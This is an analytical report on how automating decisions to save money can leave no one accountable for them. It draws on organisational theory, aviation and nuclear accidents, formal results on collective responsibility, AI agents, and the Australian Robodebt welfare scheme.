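# Automation to Save Money and Who Answers for It: Evidence from Welfare Systems, Aircraft, Trading and AI Agents

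## How automating to save money changes who answers for a decision

Organisations automate decisions partly to save money. When a benefits office, a bank or an airline gives software some of its staff's work, the wages it stops paying help cover the cost. The staff who leave could usually also explain their decisions to a manager, a court or the person affected, and could get into trouble if they explained them poorly. Software can take over the decisions without anyone taking over the duty to explain them.

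Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) warned in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that when a system displaces groups of people, accountability may be lost along with the people who held it, and harmful outcomes that no one answers for become more common. Such an outcome is an accountability gap. The term also covers cases where someone answers for the harm but could not have prevented it.

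### What accountability means

Politicians and managers use the word "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the term to a dustbin of good intentions and proposed a narrower definition that an outsider can check an institution against.

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question, and a forum, which may be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or sometimes a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify the conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. If any of these elements is missing, Bovens does not count the relationship as accountability.

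Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes answering to someone from volunteering information. A sanction can be a fine or bad publicity. It doesn't have to follow in every case, and the body hearing the account doesn't have to be the one that imposes it. An ombudsman, for example, can often only expose a failure and suggest improvements, and it is then up to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

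This rules out some things that organisations offer in place of accountability. Publishing a system's code or logs is transparency, which helps a forum but leads to accountability only if somebody in particular examines the material and can demand a justification. Control is broader than accountability, since a manager can direct what people do by setting a budget without anybody having to explain anything afterwards. Accountability looks back at conduct, though Bovens notes that it also works in advance, because people who expect hard questions adjust what they do. For example, a caseworker who may later have to defend a refusal has a reason to read the file properly.

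Accountability is also easy to confuse with causing harm, moral blame and legal liability. Suppose a clerk mistypes a date, a program stops a tenant's housing benefit, and the tenant loses the flat. The clerk helped to cause the harm but may not deserve blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. A clerk who could not have known that one typing error would stop a payment does not meet the knowledge condition. Liability concerns who must compensate the tenant, and a court might order the office to pay even if no employee was to blame. Accountability concerns who must explain to a tribunal or ombudsman why nobody caught the error. The head of the department may well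 have to do this, despite never having seen the file.

Compensation alone therefore does not close an accountability gap. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, pointed out that the search for a liable party tends to stop once someone has paid, so no one else has to answer for what happened. Accountability in her sense applies to everyone who had a part in the outcome.

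The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders have argued that the program itself can be the actor in a limited sense, because people can correct or delete a misbehaving program even when they cannot work out which human was responsible. Deborah Johnson objects that this draws attention away from the people who built the program and put it to use. Her objection looks right under Bovens's definition. A program has no obligation to justify itself, and although deleting it may prevent the next error, the people who set it running have still not answered to anybody.

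### How a saving removes a check

Budget substitution means paying for an automated system with money that used to pay for the staff, training or checks the system replaces. It usually happens in steps, and a different person may take each one. The British government's current savings plans, which ministers have published, are one example.

Automating to save money begins with a savings target. HM Treasury's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025) set out efficiency gains of almost £14 billion a year by 2028-29, about 4% of day-to-day departmental budgets. Common themes across departments included digital tools and AI, and changes to the workforce.

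The organisation then books the saving in advance. In *Public Expenditure*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister then in charge of spending at the Treasury confirmed that departments' final settlements already take account of the savings they have agreed (Jones, 2025). The practice is old. Most civil servants have never seen a spending review without some built-in budget reduction, according to Civil Service World's *Spending review 2025 everything you need to know*. A department therefore starts the year with the saving already taken out of its budget, whether or not the software later delivers it.

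The next step is to cut jobs. The National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026) reports that all 17 main departments planned to save money through workforce reforms and reductions. Most expected digital and AI tools to provide part of the savings, and many intended to cut staff through exit and redundancy schemes.

The last step is to leave unrecorded work out of the business case, the document that justifies a project by setting its expected savings or revenue against its cost. Salaries are easy to count, but it is much harder to count what experienced staff did without being asked, such as recognising an address as a hostel, ringing an applicant whose form made no sense, or telling a supervisor that the same mistake had turned up five times that week. If nobody recorded the hours this work took, the business case shows no cost for losing it.

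The National Audit Office found that the published plans do not explain how departments derived their workforce savings, so it is hard to tell from outside how often this happens in Britain. It listed over-reliance on automated systems and the loss of institutional knowledge among the risks that planners should address. It also reported that the prison and probation service for England and Wales had underestimated the staff it needed for managing sentences by about 34%, or some 5,400 full-time posts, and later had to review its assumptions about how long the work took. A business case for automation depends on the same kind of estimate, although automation did not cause that error.

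None of this proves that any British department has lost a check. The Institute for Government, a think tank, calls it sensible to define the savings first and work out headcount afterwards. Savings can also go back into the service, as the Treasury expects the health service to do with its £8.95 billion a year. HM Revenue and Customs has the largest target as a share of its budget, 13.1%, but it added 4,570 staff in 2025 as it strengthened tax compliance. Budget substitution is a choice about how to use freed time, and it puts accountability at risk when an organisation commits that time before finding out what staff had used it for.

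### An invented example: 40 reviewers become four

Suppose an office employs 40 reviewers to decide 1,000 applications a day. Each reviewer decides 25 in an eight-hour day, or one about every 19 minutes. The office then buys a system to make the decisions, and it keeps four reviewers to check all 1,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 40 | 4 |
| Cases per reviewer per day | 25 | 250 |
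| Time per case | 19 min 12 s | 1 min 55 s |
| Total review time per day | 320 hours | 32 hours |
| Written safeguard | A trained member of staff reviews every case | A trained member of staff reviews every case |

A reviewer who has 19 minutes can open the supporting documents, notice that two payslips don't match and telephone the applicant. If she has less than two minutes, she can read the system's recommendation and press "approve", but she has no time to look for a reason to disagree. The written safeguard is unchanged and still literally true, so an auditor who compared only the two sets of procedures would find nothing wrong, even though the reviewer no longer really checks the decision.

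The office should not have to restore all 19 minutes, because some of that time went on typing and fetching files, which software does faster. If a proper check of the system's work takes five minutes, 1,000 checks need 5,000 minutes, or 11 reviewers, and the office saves 29 posts instead of the 36 it had booked. Or it could keep the four reviewers, have them examine 100 cases at the old pace, and admit that nobody looks at the other 900. Either arrangement might be defensible, and the managers would know what they had chosen.

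Human review, meaning a check by a person before or after an automated decision takes effect, requires more than time. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) write that reviewers also need to know why the system proposes an action, what data it used, and whether anyone can reverse the result. Reviewers must also have the authority to refuse, and the system's design has to enforce that authority. Where these are missing, they write, the review is only a formality.

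### Three kinds of accountability gap

Sometimes nobody has the duty to answer for a decision. For example, a company might close its refunds team and leave its software refusing refunds, without making any manager answerable for the software. This is more likely when so many people contribute to an outcome that none stands out as responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands. The gap is at least easy to detect, because nobody can name the person who answers for the decision.

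A gap in accountability can also exist when a system has a named owner. Suppose a firm lists its head of operations as the owner of a pricing system that only an outside supplier can switch off. The head of operations is a nominal owner, someone who has the title but lacks the authority, information or time to act. An accountable owner has the authority, information and time to change or stop the system.

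In other cases the blame falls on the nearest person. *One of the four reviewers loses her job for approving a fraudulent application, her 212th case of the day.* Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A nominal owner is an obvious candidate, but the blame can equally fall on a junior employee whom nobody appointed as an owner.

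This last failure still meets every element of Bovens's definition, because the reviewer had to explain her conduct, a forum judged it, and she faced consequences. But she lacked control over the outcome, which is a condition for blame and not part of the definition. Bovens notes that holding the person at the top answerable for everyone, or any member answerable for the whole organisation, often meets moral objections. He considers it far more adequate morally to judge people by their actual contribution. That requires someone who can reconstruct who contributed what, and an office that has cut nine tenths of its staff may no longer have such a person.

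### What an AI agent is

The system in the invented office makes one kind of decision repeatedly. An AI agent, by contrast, is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and acts on other systems with limited supervision. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and uses a language model to determine the actions, their order and their number while the task is under way. *ASTELD* (2026) adds that an agent keeps a memory across interactions and can act without a person's approval at each step. A simple chatbot only produces text, and the user carries out any actions.

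In an AI agent, a model proposes an action, such as searching a database or sending an email, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. The model then proposes the next action, and this repeats until the task is finished. If a manager tells an agent to chase unpaid invoices, it might search the ledger, read old correspondence, write to a customer and move a payment date. The manager has chosen the goal and somebody in the IT department has granted access to the ledger, but no person has decided to move the payment date.

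Having a person approve every step would restore a human decision but lose much of the saving. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* reports tasks that ran from a handful of steps to thousands. At ten seconds per step, a person would need more than five and a half hours to approve a 2,000-step task. Approving steps separately can also miss risks that arise from how they interact. An email that looks harmless may be a serious leak if the agent read confidential records three steps earlier. The agent may also take a different route the next time it gets the same task, so approving one run does not show that the next is safe.

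AI agents differ in how much they leave to people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a scale on which a system of intermediate autonomy performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. It also notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. Somebody still has to decide which decisions are critical. The word "autonomous" can obscure this human role because it has two meanings. Medsker and Virmani point out that engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. Current agents are autonomous only in the engineers' sense. People chose their objectives and permissions and decided to deploy them, but did so earlier, and often in different departments or companies.

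### Cost pressure or complexity

A complicated system with many contributors may be enough to create an accountability gap, even without cost cutting. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that bureaucracies and companies can produce such gaps without any machine that learns. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for raising debts against welfare recipients, involved no learning AI. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports, and concluded that it was hard to blame any one person.

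Cooper and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the barriers to accountability come from how organisations produce software and fit it into institutions, and from the economic arrangements under which the industry has thrived, rather than necessarily being part of software itself. If so, the result might have been different with another budget.

Complexity and cost-cutting can both explain an accountability gap in the same case. Complexity makes a decision hard to trace, and cost-cutting can remove the people who knew how to trace it. The remedies differ, because an organisation can pay to restore a check it cut, but extra reviewers will not help much if nobody can follow the system. To show that cost pressure was the cause, an investigator would need a record of someone removing or refusing a check because of its price, and some reason to think the check would have caught the harm. Similar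 gaps in well-funded systems would count against that explanation. Each kind of evidence therefore has to be examined for whether cost pressure causes accountability gaps or whether they come with any complex system.

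## What organisational theory predicts about responsibility under cost pressure

Researchers were studying how organisations lose track of responsibility long before AI agents existed. Most of their theories describe a mechanism, so each implies what an investigator should find in an organisation's records and what would count against the theory. Jens Rasmussen treats cost pressure as a cause of accidents, whereas the mechanisms that Dennis Thompson and Helen Nissenbaum describe could operate even in an organisation with a generous budget.

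### Many hands

Thompson, a political theorist, named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He objected, as Bovens later did, both to blaming whoever is in charge and to blaming every member of an organisation alike.

Thompson would rather ask what each person did, whether it helped to cause the outcome, and whether the person acted in ignorance or under compulsion. In a later essay, *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he discusses the excuses officials give, including that somebody else would have done the same thing. This is often true in a large organisation, where one employee can easily replace another. But if it excuses the first person, it also excuses every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible.

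Ignorance is often a poor excuse. An executive who rewards a drilling team for finishing as fast as possible may not know which safety procedure the team will skip, but ought to know that the reward makes lapses more likely. Cost pressure can therefore make responsibility easier to trace, because somebody set the target and could have foreseen its effects.

If Thompson is right, investigators should find it harder to single anyone out as the number of contributors grows, whatever the budget. He expects the harm from a large organisation's failure to exceed what any set of individuals can fairly answer for, so an inquiry that divided all the responsibility among named people would be evidence against his view. An inquiry that names nobody gives his view less support than it seems to, because the investigators may have chosen not to assign blame. The commission on the September 11 attacks said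 that it did not aim to assign individual blame. Thompson reports that one of its co-chairs later gave a political reason for this, saying that a list of culprits would have split the commission and ruined its credibility.

Thompson proposes appointing overseers who must watch how the organisation works and change it, or recommend changes, before something goes wrong. They need independence and inside knowledge, which tend to conflict because the people who know an organisation best usually have friends there. Thompson admits that appointing overseers adds to the number of people who share responsibility. Paying them is also awkward for an organisation that is automating to employ fewer people.

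Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996 and described three more barriers to accountability. Developers treat bugs as a fact of life, so nobody asks whether someone was at fault for an error. People blame the computer as though it could be morally responsible. Software companies own and sell their products but use licence terms to disclaim liability for the harm those products do. Nissenbaum, Cooper and colleagues have since revisited these barriers for machine learning.

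These barriers can arise without budget cuts, so they should appear in well-funded systems too, although a company that does not pay for harm has less reason to pay for testing. If a harmful software error promptly led a named supplier to explain its actions and accept the consequences, the barriers would not have prevented accountability in that case.

### Drifting towards an accident

Cost plays a larger part in Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. Past the first, the organisation goes bankrupt. Past the second, staff have more work than they can bear. Past the third, control fails and an accident may follow. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move work towards the boundary where accidents happen.

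Rasmussen concludes that when cost pressure dominates, layered defences are likely to decay over time. This can happen without anyone deciding to be unsafe. People vary how they do a task from day to day and keep the variations that save time. Hazardous industries have several layers of protection, so when someone skips one check, usually nothing happens. Whether skipping it is safe depends on which other checks people in other departments have already dropped, which the person skipping it cannot see.

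Rasmussen illustrates this with the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes equipment that a shipyard had added, overloaded lorries, too many passengers, the managers' decision to transfer the ship to Zeebrugge, and time pressure on the crew. Each decision-maker was trying to save money or time in one part of the business, and none had the whole picture. Rasmussen thinks that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, some other ordinary variation would very likely have caused the accident later.

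The model also explains who gets the blame. Workers almost never follow written rules to the letter, which is why working to rule is an effective form of strike. So after an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did. In an office that has cut its reviewers from 40 to four, the savings target and the workload both push reviewers towards approving cases without reading them. The written procedure still requires them to read every case, so they have to break it to keep up with the queue.

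If Rasmussen's account is right, the records should show several checks weakening gradually, in different parts of the organisation, each for reasons of money or time. It would be evidence against the account if the checks were intact until the day of the accident, or, at least for the account as a theory about cost, if organisations with plenty of money let their checks decay just as far. His own evidence cannot settle this, because he worked backwards from accidents and did not compare the organisations involved with others that stayed safe under the same pressure. People also drop checks to save themselves effort, so a lapsed check does not prove that there was pressure to cut costs.

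The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers openly raised the level of damage they considered acceptable, through official reviews. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

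She argued that budgets and schedules mattered because they shaped what people came to regard as normal. She rejected the simpler explanation that managers knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule. Her theory predicts that records will show people accepting each departure from the original standard and giving technical reasons for it. Memos showing that managers knew they were over the limit and hid it would contradict her theory.

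If Vaughan is right, the people who removed a check may have sincerely believed it was unnecessary, in which case there will be no record of anyone removing it because of its cost.

### Where the caseworker's discretion goes

Rasmussen and Vaughan wrote about work done by people. In 2002 Bovens and Stavros Zouridis published a study of how software took over work at the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials there had once judged each case on its merits. Later they filled in forms on a screen, which narrowed their choices, and eventually computers handled most cases from start to finish.

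Discretion moved from caseworkers to the people who designed the system, because somebody has to turn a vague legal phrase into a rule that a computer can apply. If a law lets an office waive a debt in cases of hardship, for example, a caseworker can decide what counts as hardship each time, but a programmer or policy lawyer has to decide once for everybody. Bovens and Zouridis worried that courts and parliaments had well-developed ways of checking caseworkers' decisions but much weaker ways of checking the designers'.

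Bovens and Zouridis's theory implies that, after automation, the staff who deal with the public will be unable to explain or change decisions, and that the same error will recur in every case of the same type. If caseworkers still often overrode the computer, and similar applicants still got different results in different offices, then discretion would not have moved from the caseworkers to the system's designers. The theory applies whatever the reason for automating. When the aim is to save money, the promised savings are often the caseworkers' salaries, and nobody may think to make the designers answerable in their place.

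The result can be what the writer Dan Davies, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), calls an accountability sink. For example, when a passenger loses a seat and complains at the airline's desk, the employee there is only applying a policy they cannot change, and the managers who could change it never hear from the passenger. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes such sinks as structures that absorb blame, and gives a dense bureaucracy and an algorithm that nobody can inspect as examples.

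A single manager can create an accountability sink by writing a refund policy and keeping no channel for complaints. An investigator could check whether a company has a sink by following some complaints. If they regularly reach a person who can change the rule, and the rule sometimes changes, there is no sink. A budget cut could easily create one by closing the complaints team, but so could a manager who disliked complaints.

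### The moral crumple zone

Sometimes someone does take the blame, but it is the wrong person. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) argues by analogy that a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest operator.

One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water through the plant's steam generators. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup pumps started. But a relief valve jammed open and let water drain out. The backup supply was also blocked, because a worker had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed that those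 valves were closed.

The operators also could not directly read the water level in the steam generator tank. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission that investigated found problems throughout the system, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been minor. Elish objects that the headlines left out the people who had designed the control room, run the plant and regulated it, though she does not deny that the operators made mistakes.

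Money appears in this history, but not as the main cause. Workers' instructions for testing the valves and recording the tests cut corners, which saved the managers money and time. The managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe. This is some evidence that cost pressure weakened a check that might have revealed the closed valves. But the sociologist Charles Perrow used the same accident as his main example of a "normal accident", one that a system will produce sooner or later because its parts interact quickly and in complicated ways. The history fits both explanations, so it doesn't show which is correct.

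Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured the aircraft's speed. The autopilot could not work without a speed reading, so it disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. The computer also stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the aircraft. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The other tried to correct him, but neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

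The automation then misled the pilots further. When the nose was extremely high, the computer rejected its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

The French investigators listed several causes, including the frozen tubes, the crew's training and responses, and the design of the warnings. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, and some mentioned only further down that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers watching an autopilot fly, and Elish cites research showing that people lose skills they do not practise. She also points to the certification rules, under which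 an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Under those rules, only the pilot can officially have failed when the handover goes wrong.

Aviation law had left responsibility with pilots for decades. In *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (Slate, 2016), Elish describes a study of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots that she and Tim Hwang had published the year before. They found that responsibility stayed with pilots while automated systems took over more and more of the control of flight. An American regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over it, and courts have consistently upheld this.

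Elish saw the same pattern beginning after one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief quickly suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

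Some operators escape blame. After the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine, the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and partly because the technicians had no way of seeing that anything was wrong. She thinks a moral crumple zone is more likely when an accident becomes widely known immediately and the machine did what its designers intended.

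These conditions make the idea testable, and the pilots in the two later Boeing 737 MAX crashes are an obvious test case. Elish chose two famous accidents to illustrate the concept, so they show only that such blame occurs. She writes about American public opinion, not legal liability, and notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. Her theory does not require cost pressure, but an organisation that keeps only one person beside a machine also determines who will be nearest when it fails.

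### Three approvers who all say yes

Some computer scientists and logicians have tried to define these problems exactly. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla all vote to approve a payment that turns out to be fraudulent. If being responsible means having been able to stop the payment whatever the other two did, then whether any of them is responsible depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | Who could have stopped the payment alone? | Result |
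|---|---|---|
| Two votes out of three are enough | Nobody | Gap |
| Any one person can veto | Ann, Ben and Carla | Diffusion |
| Carla decides and the others advise | Carla | One responsible person |

Under majority rule, if only one of Ann, Ben and Carla had voted no, the payment would still have gone through by two votes to one. Under the veto rule, each of them could have blocked it, and each can now ask why the others didn't. Psychologists use "diffusion of responsibility" for people's tendency to do less when others share a duty. In this literature, the term means only that more than one person could have prevented the outcome, and experiments are needed to show whether people then make less effort.

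Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, studied yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far. They proved that a responsibility gap is impossible if and only if every route to a decision passes through a point at which one person can guarantee either answer. They call this arrangement an elected dictatorship, because the group's earlier choices may determine who that person is.

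The theorem shows that the veto rule solves only part of the problem. Ann can guarantee that a payment is refused, but nobody can guarantee that it is approved. So if the group wrongly refuses a payment, no member could have ensured that it went through, and the gap reappears. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of death-row clemency, which in many American states requires the support of both a board and the governor. If both refuse and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, each can truthfully say that the other could have refused anyway. The gap remains even if the board decides first. The same would apply to a benefits office that pays a claim only when a fraud check, a caseworker and a supervisor all agree.

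Avoiding diffusion is difficult too. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), Naumov and Tao consider people who act in turn and can see all the earlier moves. They prove that an arrangement that never makes two people responsible for the same outcome must be an elected dictatorship, and that with only two people, one of them must be in charge from the start. But putting one party in charge does not always prevent diffusion. The US Congress can pass or kill a bill whatever the president does, because it can override a veto. When it fails to override one, both Congress and the president are responsible for the bill's failure, because either could have saved it.

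In this framework, a manager cannot escape responsibility by setting up a committee. Naumov and Tao imagine a dean who can either decide a question or pass it to three academics, who vote by secret ballot. None of the academics is individually responsible for the result, but the dean always is, because the dean could have chosen either answer before handing the question over. The same seems true of a manager who could have decided a case but gave it to an AI agent. This reasoning would not apply to a nominal owner who never had the power to decide the case.

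Naumov and Tao also require that a responsible person knew how to prevent the outcome, not just that they had the power to. If Alice hides a long straw and a short one in her hand, Bob is able to pick the long one, but he doesn't know which it is. A reviewer with less than two minutes per case is in much the same position, because she can press "approve" or "refuse" but has no means of telling which is correct. The equivalence between having no gap and having an elected dictatorship fails once some people lack information in this way, and also when there is a third possible answer, such as "maybe".

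The majority-rule gap also depends on the definition. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts people as responsible if adding their choice to the choices of some of the others made a previously uncertain outcome certain. Ann's yes alone leaves the payment undecided, and adding Ben's yes settles it. The same is true of any two of the three, so all three are responsible. The paper divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing a joint result, which would give them equal shares here.

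Thompson would presumably agree, because he refuses to excuse people on the grounds that others would have done the same. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2009) also call philosophers' findings of shortfalls in individual responsibility "too quick" and blame the method behind them. A company should therefore not tell its approvers that a majority vote leaves them with nothing to answer for, since each of them can still explain to an auditor why she voted yes.

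Making several people responsible can be a safety net, as Mohsen and Naumov (2026) argue in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*. If two people could each have stopped every harmful outcome, one careless or dishonest person cannot cause harm unless the other also fails to act. They prove that if a decision process can guarantee at least *k* responsible people for every harmful outcome, control can be redistributed so that exactly *k* people are enough.

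If three people approve payments by majority vote, none of them could have stopped a bad payment alone, whereas either of two approvers could have if each had a veto. The company with fewer approvers is better protected against bad payments, so cutting staff does not by itself show that a check has gone. That depends on which powers were lost when people left. The proofs assume that the remaining people have time to use their powers, and this is usually the assumption that a savings plan puts at risk.

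### What the literature and practitioners say about AI

Nguyen and colleagues identified 20 conditions, in nine categories, under which nobody can answer for an AI system. They analysed 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds, seven legal and seven a mixture of social and technical. Some of the conditions are forms of the many-hands problem, within one organisation or between a supplier and its customers. Others are newer, such as AI agents that start further agents until nobody can follow the chain.

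The list includes profit prioritisation, meaning incentives that put efficiency, speed or profit ahead of accountability. The researchers assigned 23 passages from the papers and 20 from the interviews to this category. They assigned three from each to nominal responsibility, meaning that there is an owner in name only.

Cost pressure has about seven times as much supporting text as nominal ownership, but the researchers warn that these counts do not measure how common each condition is. The papers came from a search for variants of the word "unaccountable", so they were already about failures. The interviews came from a broader project whose questions did not cover all 20 conditions. People may also talk more readily about profit than about colleagues with empty titles.

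The study is more useful for the links it draws between conditions. In one, economic pressure leads companies to keep their models and methods confidential to protect their market, so outsiders cannot find out how a decision was made. Cutting reviewers is a separate mechanism, and restoring them would not fix this problem. The researchers kept a link if at least three passages described one condition as leading to another, so this link is a well-supported hypothesis, not a measured effect.

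The researchers also turned the conditions into 20 questions and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. They found 17 of the conditions, but not profit prioritisation. They acknowledge that public documents might not reveal commercial pressure, but the example suggests that accountability can fail badly without a savings target.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some of these conditions make accountability impossible. This is convincing when the only candidate to be held accountable is an AI system, because it cannot suffer a penalty. They accept that other conditions have ordinary remedies, and that an organisation can deal with diffused responsibility among its staff by assigning it clearly. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that accountability is impossible under formally specified conditions. Like the voting theorems, this proof applies to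 a company only if the company meets those conditions.

### Whether automation creates a special gap

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that manufacturers lack control over machines that learn, so it is hard to hold them responsible for what the machines do. He concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions. Several philosophers think this worry is misplaced.

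Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that this argument treats responsibility as more rigid than it is. People hold one another responsible by asking for reasons, criticising, and demanding that someone put things right, and these practices can adapt to new technology. Someone who was not to blame for a machine's error can still have a duty to correct it and prevent the next one.

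Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenges people who believe in responsibility gaps to say exactly when one occurs, because it is far from clear that unpredictable behaviour by a machine is enough. He also asks them to explain why a gap would be so bad. The first challenge is strong, since people have always used things they could not fully predict. A computer scientist whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared AI to a dog. If a dog bites someone, the victim sues the owner, who need not have foreseen that particular bite.

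*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap "a mirage". It argues that current AI systems cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it remains with the people who design, deploy and operate them.

These arguments show that a learning machine does not make it impossible in principle to hold anybody responsible. People who chose to deploy the machine knowing that it was unpredictable can be responsible for taking that risk. But the arguments establish only that somebody ought to answer. The passenger at the airline desk still cannot reach that person, and the reviewer still loses her job over a decision she had no time to check. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that companies could deploy so many AI agents that they produce a flood of activity with no responsible entity behind it. Even if each agent has an owner somewhere, as a sceptic can reply, that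 does little to help a victim who cannot find out who the owner is.

The sceptics' argument also makes it harder to excuse an organisation. If nothing about the machine itself prevents people from answering for it, then an accountability gap must come from something people did or neglected, such as giving an owner no authority, keeping no records, or cutting the job of the person who used to check in order to save a salary.

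## Public inquiries into automated welfare systems

Organisations rarely write down that they are removing a safeguard because it costs too much, and outsiders seldom see such records. Public inquiries and lawsuits can force officials to hand them over and explain them. This has happened with three systems that governments used to recover money from people on benefits: Robodebt in Australia, the fraud controls on childcare benefit in the Netherlands, and MiDAS in Michigan. In each case the authorities wrongly pursued tens of thousands of people.

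### Robodebt: a saving that depended on not investigating

Australia's Department of Human Services ran Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, traced the scheme to a search for budget savings. The government had listed budget control and debt reduction second among its election priorities. In May 2015 it adopted a package of welfare measures it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the measure that became Robodebt. A legal blog reprinted much of the Commission's overview as *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

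For years, the department had compared its records with tax office data. When the income an employer reported did not match what a recipient had declared, a compliance officer might open the file, contact the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, require the employer to supply details of the recipient's pay. Officers did this for roughly the 20,000 most suspicious files each year.

The new proposal covered 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years. Officers reviewing 20,000 files a year would have needed more than four decades, so the department planned to stop investigating. It would treat the tax office figure as correct unless the recipient proved otherwise, and most cases would run entirely online. The Commission described this reduction in human involvement as "critical to achieving the predicted savings".

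Recipients now had to do the investigating. They received a letter telling them to go online and explain the mismatch, and if they did not, the system could raise a debt and add a 10% penalty. Some had to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

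### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually knew only what someone had earned over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt estimated fortnightly earnings by dividing a year's income by 26, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* explains.

Suppose Mia is out of work for the first half of the year and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a claimant earns above A$100. (These rates are invented to keep the sums simple.)

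| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,850, and the penalty raises the demand to A$6,435. Mia reported her income correctly and owes nothing. A compliance officer who asked her employer when she had started work would have seen this at once. The calculation would also have been correct if the employer had told the tax office that she worked only in the second half of the year, but employers did not have to be that precise.

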